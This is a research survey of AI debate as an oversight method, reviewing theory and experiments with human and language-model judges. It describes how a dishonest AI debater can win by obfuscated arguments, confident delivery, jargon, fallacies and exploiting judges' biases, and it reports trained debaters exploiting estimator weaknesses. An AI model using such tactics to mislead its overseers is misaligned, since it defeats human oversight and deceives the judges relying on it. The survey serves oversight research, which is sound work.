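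A debate can therefore settle questions that would take the judge an astronomically long time to work through. The judge follows only the one line of argument that the debaters choose, and if both play perfectly, the answer depends on that line.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and one limitation is important for credibility. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE we can *choose* a judge for which perfect debating gives the right answer, but it does not guarantee this for every judge. For example, a procedure that always picks the more confident debater also finishes in a feasible time, but perfect debating before that judge would consist of sounding confident.

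Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that the success of debate depends on how people judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to change when somebody points out the bias could reach better verdicts with debate than alone. But debate could worsen the verdicts of a judge who welcomes misleading evidence for a favourite belief and rejects explanations of what is wrong with it, since the debaters' best strategy would be to exploit that weakness. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability, but say that this is only intuition. They recommend finding out by experiment, with people playing the part of the AI systems.

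One remedy Irving and colleagues suggested, a majority vote among several judges, helps only if each judge is right more than half the time. If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 35%. If all three are swayed by the same confident manner, their errors are not independent, so adding judges will help less.

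### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The dispute about 1,024 accounts went smoothly because B knew which half of A's total was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from locating the error by making what they call an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but the argument is long and neither knows which step it is.

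They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can deny that these factors exist by picking a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can answer with a mathematical test proving that factors exist. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof of the test contains a mistake, but that it's impossible to say where.

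Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried about physics. They constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. To do this, they added supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many such steps, a debater defending a false answer has assumed several false things, each sounding like something an honest debater would say.

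Checking random steps does not help the judge much. Suppose the judge thinks a thousand-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. Checking a random step and finding it correct raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.03%. After the judge has checked a hundred different steps and found them all correct, it is still only about 53%.

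The judge then has one debater's word that the argument is sound and the other's word that it isn't. The carry-over argument applies fully here, since there is no step the judge can check to settle the matter. Judging by confidence also favours the dishonest debater, who can defend every step firmly, while the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

Anonymity even does some harm here. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may know from intuition, formed by seeing many similar problems, that an argument is flawed, but be unable to explain why in steps a layperson could follow. With human experts, the judge might reasonably trust the one with the better record, but if the debaters are copies of one model, neither has a better record.

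They concluded that debate is reliable only where the debaters could find a flaw if one existed, for instance because the argument is short enough to search or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They were less certain how much obfuscation helps a dishonest debater in debates without a fixed structure, which already allow simpler tactics such as ambiguity or changing the subject.

### Prover-estimator debate

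*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each claim is. The prover then picks a claim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and in the last round a person judges whether a very small claim is true.

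In that last round, the prover's reward is

direction × (truth − probability),

where direction is +1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if the prover called it too high, and truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula, but compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities it goes on to give to the parts of that claim.

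Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one at random, calls 90% too low and has it judged, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. So the prover gains nothing on average from obfuscation, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw. Sounding sure doesn't help either side, because the reward depends on the numbers and the final judgment. This way of scoring removes much more of the speaker's character than anonymity does.

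An honest prover can win only if it can correctly answer every claim into which the argument divides and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims, an error rate of 1% in each could overturn it up to 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. A long mathematical proof is very unstable, because one mistake may invalidate the whole argument.

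The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and an honest estimator can still do well on average against a dishonest prover. This guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the judge may get any particular question wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper, which had defined stability differently.

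Other assumptions make the result harder to use. The proven limit on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims but more than a billion for ten, so the number of claims has to stay small. The proof uses the true answers to construct a good estimator, which shows that one exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The paper also assumes that human judgment in the last round is correct and leaves systematic human errors to future work, so a judge who can be misled about even the smallest claim would still be a weakness.

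Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the two roles on questions about long reading passages. They report that the debates failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn in training, and not merely to the models' size. But both models were very small, with about a billion parameters, and the set-up differed from the theory. They trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger language model, whereas in the theory it competes directly with the prover. To represent stability, they took a majority vote on the final small claims, which makes those verdicts less noisy but does not make an argument depend less on each of its steps. Their result is a reason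 to doubt that the protocol will be easy to train, but it leaves open whether the protocol would work with more capable models and rewards closer to the theory.

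## How human judges decide AI debates

Irving and Askell recommended experiments with people to test whether human judgment is good enough for AI debate to work. Researchers have since run several experiments on questions with known answers, so we can say how often judges choose the right one, but it is harder to find out why.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates were short and held without full access to the information.

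A year later, Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could not see the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and needed about 40% less quoted text.

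Judges who heard a single speaker, the consultant, were 24 points more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, and hearing two opponents added another ten points. Quotation checking does not explain the ten-point gain, because judges saw checked quotations in both conditions and a consultant could quote as much per round as two debaters together. It may explain much of the 24-point gain, but the comparison cannot show how much.

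Hiding the story from the judges probably helped as well. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is more useful when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to change a belief they already hold. The judges in New York learned everything they knew about the story from the debaters.

Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could challenge the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, the consultant caused 52% of the mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful speakers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

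They also tried GPT-4, a language model, as the debater and the consultant, and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at either deceiving or arguing. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. Their human judges were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. This fits the prediction that a skilled speaker with no opponent is more convincing whether right or wrong.

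### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had strong views. The judges were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge said whether a claim was true, questioned either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

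| Judges' general view | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse, mostly because a mistaken consultant could talk them out of a correct answer. When a consultant disagreed with judges who had been right, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges' final answers were still right, compared with 60.9% of the sceptical judges'.

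We calculate from the published figures that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. This gap of about 21 points is larger than the eight-point gap that Bond and DePaulo found in lie detection. But the judges still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they could ask questions and had some knowledge of COVID-19 to compare with the consultant's claims.

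Judges also had a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right in debate than in consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25.

A judge in these experiments gains nothing by trusting every consultant, but real users usually know that an AI system is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation using difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Participants gave their own answers and then talked to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

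Recchia and colleagues were concerned about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Reading both sides improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but brought no advantage overall. An overall gain is difficult because the model is right three times as often as it is wrong. If a procedure makes people distrust the model more, and they reject an additional 1% of its right answers, they have to reject an additional 3% of its wrong ones to break even.

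In a second study, participants searched the internet to check long answers from GPT-4, and one group also received the model's advice on how to do the research. People in both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy is sensible by Hardwig's standards and makes good use of the model's track record. But it doesn't show that people can tell when the model is wrong, and it will help less as models become able to answer every question their users can.

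### The same debates before people and language models

Carro and colleagues compared human judges with weaker AI models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it was only exploring the technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words.

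The 507 participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain (p = .028), and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy. The debate group therefore started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and below chance. If its members had ignored their first answers and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, a rise more than half as large as the reported gain.

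The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates in this condition. If 92 people guessed at random, their accuracy would be at least as far from 50% as these judges' accuracy about one time in six. The evidence is stronger if we include the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Accuracy after the debate was 61.3% for both sets of judges combined.

Carro and colleagues asked another group of judges about a different statement on the same development, to see whether judges had learned anything general. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the figure for the debated statement but not reliably better than chance. The researchers also concede that no subject experts checked their statements.

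They gave the same debates to language models. The table shows some results for models that answered without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

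Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, oversimplifies the contrast. The human judges started at 41% accuracy and had much room to improve, whereas most of the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training and could already answer correctly. Even after the debate, the human judges were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma.

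To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject. The false belief lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy to 13.1%, and debate lowered it further, to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief was 3.5%, and debate raised it to 20.2%. So debate can correct an artificial prejudice in a model, but not reliably. This is partly because the models were instructed to answer from their assigned point of view, yet also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

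Carro and colleagues tentatively explain the pattern by suggesting that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability to learn much from them, and Gemma may have been too weak to follow their arguments. But human judges, who presumably differed from the debaters more than the large models did, benefited. People and language models differ in more than capability, so this explanation needs an experiment that varies the capability gap directly.

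### Juries

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. A trick that debaters learn to use on one juror may fail on another, unless both jurors have the same weakness.

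Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. They first grouped people who had already judged debates individually into juries and counted their votes. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to jurors who reported more confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. For comparison, a majority of three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would be right about 67% of the time.

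Discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Those who talked for three to ten minutes after a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people instead deliberated with two language models, each arguing for a different statement, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are more accurate. In this experiment they were, and 74% of judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about detective stories, and those who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Giving their votes more weight would not have helped. Weighting by confidence would also encourage debaters to make judges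 feel certain.

Language models made worse jurors than people when every juror was a copy of the same model. Carro and colleagues formed juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true general belief and some with a false one. Forcing the jurors to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from juries that started with a majority holding the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

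The jurors tended to give in to the majority. Although they were not required to agree, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answers during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Minority jurors with the true belief gave in somewhat more often than those with the false belief (29.3% versus 21.1%), even though they had been more confident. The difference between these two minority groups was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that wrong answers persuade models better than right ones.

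In juries of seven drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation, while in juries of seven copies of one model it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Voudouris and his co-authors would expect this, but the jurors in the mixed juries also had different fictional ages, occupations and other personal characteristics, so we cannot tell whether the models or these characteristics made the difference. The debaters in these experiments also did not try to exploit the jury, and a debater trained to win might find arguments that fool several models at once.

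### Debates in a misleading style

The accuracy figures so far don't show what the judges were responding to. In the COVID-19 debates, the speakers mainly discussed evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used two language models to analyze the transcripts. In about two thirds of cases, both found that the debaters had cited conflicting evidence. They seldom found attempts to build rapport, tell stories or encourage empathy. But nobody had rewarded the debaters for winning, and a style they rarely used might still have persuaded the judges.

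Liu and colleagues tested four such styles. They took four detective stories from a website and had two AI debaters accuse different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each debate had six speeches: two accounts of the case, two accusations and two rebuttals. For each story, they wrote one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a misleading style, making 68 debates in all. The guilty suspect's accuser used the style in eight of the sixteen, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other eight. A style that helped both accusers equally would therefore change verdicts without making them more accurate.

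The four styles were:

- *anchoring*, or returning to an early point and treating it as the standard for judging everything else;
- *fallacies*, such as drawing a broad conclusion from one incident or misrepresenting the opponent's position;
- *jargon*, or describing ordinary facts in legal or technical terms that add no information;
- *verbosity*, or making the case longer by adding another supporting reason.

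The study recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about. Each participant judged one debate without seeing the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the right side.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the misleading styles, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the side with the misleading style. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

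The plain debates, in which neither speaker used a misleading style, complicate this result because judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. A misleading style therefore did not help the first speaker, and the entire shift came from debates in which the second speaker used one. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so 70.8% may be somewhat too high. But the statistical model assumes that a style helps both speakers about equally, and the raw figures do not support that assumption.

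No single style had a statistically significant effect.

| Style | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only about 75 people judged each style, which is too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The result for fallacies is still interesting, because judges who decided on the quality of the reasoning should have turned against a debater who reasoned badly, but the estimated effect was slightly in the debater's favour. Verbosity is the least clear test of style, because the longer speech also contained an extra reason and more facts, which a judge could properly count in its favour.

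Liu and colleagues kept a misleading version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the side using the style and moved none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new one. An ordinary speech full of jargon would probably have less effect than these selected speeches. However, a debater in training would also keep whatever worked on the judge, so the selection is less of a problem for predicting the results of training.

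Second, the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side used a misleading style, so the opponent could not respond to a fallacy. The experiment measures how vulnerable judges are before anybody warns them. If the opponent could have said, "My opponent calls this a 'localized temporal inconsistency', but all it means is that one witness gave the wrong time," the jargon might have hurt the debater who used it.

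The judges were also not very accurate, and were right about 52% of the time across all the debates. They had little opportunity to do better because, unlike the judges in New York, they could not question the debaters or ask for another round.

### Noticing the style, and looking at the evidence

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debates. Of the 297 who had read a misleading speech, 88 (30%) correctly named the side that used the misleading style, and 33 (11%) also named the style. Many judges reported bias where there was none. In the plain debates, 49% said they had noticed it, compared with 55% in the misleading debates.

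Judges who correctly identified the biased debater had voted for that debater less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that people may discount an argument once they notice the bias. The vote could also have influenced the answer, since judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had just voted against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. Judges who identified the biased debater were about as accurate about the culprit as the others (52% against 51%). They may have rejected some correct accusations because of the debater's style.

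People who had judged debates before were no more accurate than others, and neither were people who said they already knew about the kind of bias in the speech.

Two thirds of the judges explained their verdicts in writing. The 56 who mainly relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the other 186. Physical evidence helps when it points to the culprit, as it did in a story about a stolen necklace that accounts for most of this difference. The thief's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet, and 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong had noticed that another guest, a colonel, had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. In a story about a missing footballer, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, at 63% against 76%.

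Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the misleading styles. Judges who relied on it still sided with the debater using a misleading style in 31 of 45 cases. A judge can attend to the right kind of evidence and still accept one debater's account of what it proves, much as Chaiken and Maheswaran's readers did with the answering machine.

### Who speaks first

Experimenters have mostly tried to prevent speaking order from affecting judges' decisions. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then let them take turns. Carro and colleagues had the debaters speak simultaneously in every round, because they had found in earlier work that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also produced every debate in both orders.

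Speaking first seemed to help in the detective debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the guilty suspect spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%.

Liu and colleagues describe speaking order as balanced because the truthful side opened in two stories and replied in the other two. But they never reversed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side opened may have been easier. The website's readers had the full text, so their accusations provide a rough check on difficulty. The table shows the share of their accusations against the two suspects that named the guilty one, along with the accuracy of the debate judges who explained their verdicts.

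| Story | Truthful side spoke | Readers who picked the culprit over the rival | Debate judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |

The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second were no harder than the others for people who read them in full. This makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible but does not prove it, because the debaters presented only part of each story and might have made a strong case look weak. Four stories are also too few for differences between them to average out. Holding each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

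### Style and credibility

We learn less about credibility from these experiments than from the older psychological ones, because the researchers did not vary what judges believed about a speaker while keeping the speech the same. Most of them tried to keep credibility equal. Michael and colleagues hid the debaters' identities until the session ended. The dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they also hid the writing times by showing the judge the latest speeches only when both were ready. In the COVID-19 experiment and the one by Carro and colleagues, the same model played both debaters.

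Recchia and colleagues told everyone the same thing about the speaker's reliability. Khan and colleagues compared stronger and weaker consultants, which changes the quality of the arguments as well as any impression of competence.

Only Liu and colleagues deliberately varied something that might make one debater seem more credible than the other, namely style. Of their four styles, jargon signals authority most clearly, but its estimated effect of 7.2 points could be due to chance. They also did not ask judges how knowledgeable or honest each debater seemed. If jargon did change some verdicts, judges may have thought the debater was an expert, or they may have lost track of the argument and guessed.

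An experimenter could test this directly by giving two groups of judges the same debate about the company's reserves. One group would read that A had correctly answered 95% of earlier questions about company accounts, and the other would read that the figure was 55%. Half of each group would see checked quotations, and the other half would see only the debaters' own summaries. If Aristotle was right about uncertainty, A's record should influence both halves, but it should influence the judges who saw no quotations more.

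## How language-model judges treat claims and authority

Language models will often judge AI debates, and they are easier to study than people. An experimenter can give a model the same text hundreds of times and change only one line, such as a label attributing one of the answers to an expert.

In Carro and colleagues' comparison of model judges with people, debate did not reliably help most of the model judges. Earlier results were also mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the story under discussion. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the work to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Kenton's team found smaller gains over consultancy, and weak gains or none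 where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In that case the debaters have no hidden evidence to pass on, so debate can help only by making the judge better at assessing what it can already see.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested judges with access to all the information. In their *proposer-critic debate*, a proposer model solves a problem, and a critic model reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Both debaters win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees with it.

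In the dispute about the company's cash reserves, B would be free to say that A was right, so B's disagreement would be informative, unlike that of a debater assigned to oppose A.

Elasky and colleagues compared this with *open consultancy*, in which there is no critic and the proposer defends its own solution, which may be wrong. Consultants in other experiments have often had to defend an assigned answer.

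The problems came from two collections. One contained 976 programming problems, for which a correct program has to pass hidden tests. The other, ARC-AGI-2, contained 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge received the whole problem and solution, so in principle it could have checked everything itself.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

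F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. A second F1 score measures in the same way how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 61 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 61%, but its F1 scores are 0.76 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

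### Where the critic helped

The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. In the model names, "122B" means 122 billion weights. Each judge is a smaller or older model from the same family as its debaters.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Consultancy | Debate | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
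| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 69.2 | 83.3 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 77.7 | 79.1 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | 74.1 | 73.9 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The share of verdicts that wrongly approved a solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings.

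One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, added one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the total for a tree with *n* nodes is at least 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this limit itself, then tested the program with three nodes and a total below the limit. The program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of the requested total, and the judge rejected the program.

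The critic's first assessment was enough to produce these gains. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues then replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and kept the same transcripts. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better in consultancy (80.5, up from 69.2) and hardly any better in debate (83.7, up from 83.3).

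The judge's instructions also mattered. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace the program through an example. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 77.4 in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge score lower when it had no critic.

Some of the judge's mistakes showed too little trust. In one case, the proposer had written a correct program and the critic agreed that it was correct. The judge rejected it because of a supposed bug that would have corrupted the end of a list, but the line above prevented that.

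### Checking the critic or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues argue that a second condition has to hold: the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarise. To measure this, they had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and fill in a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the judge had worked anything out for itself or had only repeated what the debaters said. The second and third columns below give the percentage of *correct* verdicts in which Claude found independent checking. We calculated the last two columns from the published error counts.

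| Judge | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate | Judge right in debate | Critic right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The drop was larger when the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment. Compared with when the judge saw the solution alone, checking fell from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

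In one gpt-oss debate, the critic said that the program gave the wrong output when the input *n* was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1, although the critic mistakenly said it printed 0. The judge wrote in a table of test cases that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. Although the program had no such rule, the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The percentages are rough because each figure for the programming judges rests on 51 to 89 verdicts, giving a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, and no person checked Claude's assessments. The fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain. But a judge can write what looks like a check without having done one, as the invented table shows.

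Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can suggest a rule but not establish it. The pairings also cannot separate the two conditions, because every judge that checked its critic had a critic better than itself, and the two that did not check had critics no better than themselves. Testing whether both conditions are necessary would require a judge that checks a poor critic, or one that merely repeats a good critic.

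The last two columns of the table give a further reason for doubt. In every pairing, a judge that copied its critic would have been right about as often as the real judge. The Qwen3.5-35B judge would have done slightly better by copying. It wrote out checks in 98% of its correct verdicts, but on balance they did not make it more accurate than the critic. The gpt-oss judge would have done worse by copying. It was right 83.3% of the time when it saw only the solution and 83.1% after a debate, so it may have disregarded the critic more than it deferred to it.

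In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (rewritten in June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal concede that judges are "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This gap does not prove that the critic caused the judge's errors, because critics tend to be wrong about hard problems, which the judge might also have got wrong without help. The judge and critic also belong to the same family of models, so they may make the same mistakes independently. A better test would show a judge the same solution twice and reverse only the critic's assessment.

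The post also adds mathematics problems, and reports that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing from debate on programs, scored 68.2 with consultancy and 74.6 with debate on mathematics. But the same judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, so debate only avoided the damage that the consultant's speeches had done.

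A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for giving a balanced mixture of verdicts, which might favour debate even if the judge were guessing. Elasky calculated that this could explain about one point of the 14-point gain for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and reported that ordinary accuracy also rose by 7.6 points. The commenter also objected that a critic who may agree is not an opponent, so the method is only a more elaborate way of grading answers. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. This limits what the results imply for AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. A judge can benefit from repeating the verdict of a critic who says what it believes, but if an opponent always disagreed, repeating its verdict would mean rejecting every answer.

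### Labels the judge does not mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested authority more directly by changing the description of a text's author. They gave two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each model had to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. A line below the texts described each author, and the researchers then swapped the descriptions.

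GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as coming from "a human expert in the field" and the second as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. The expert label moved its choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a label that identified the author only as human. In their explanations, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned the labels.

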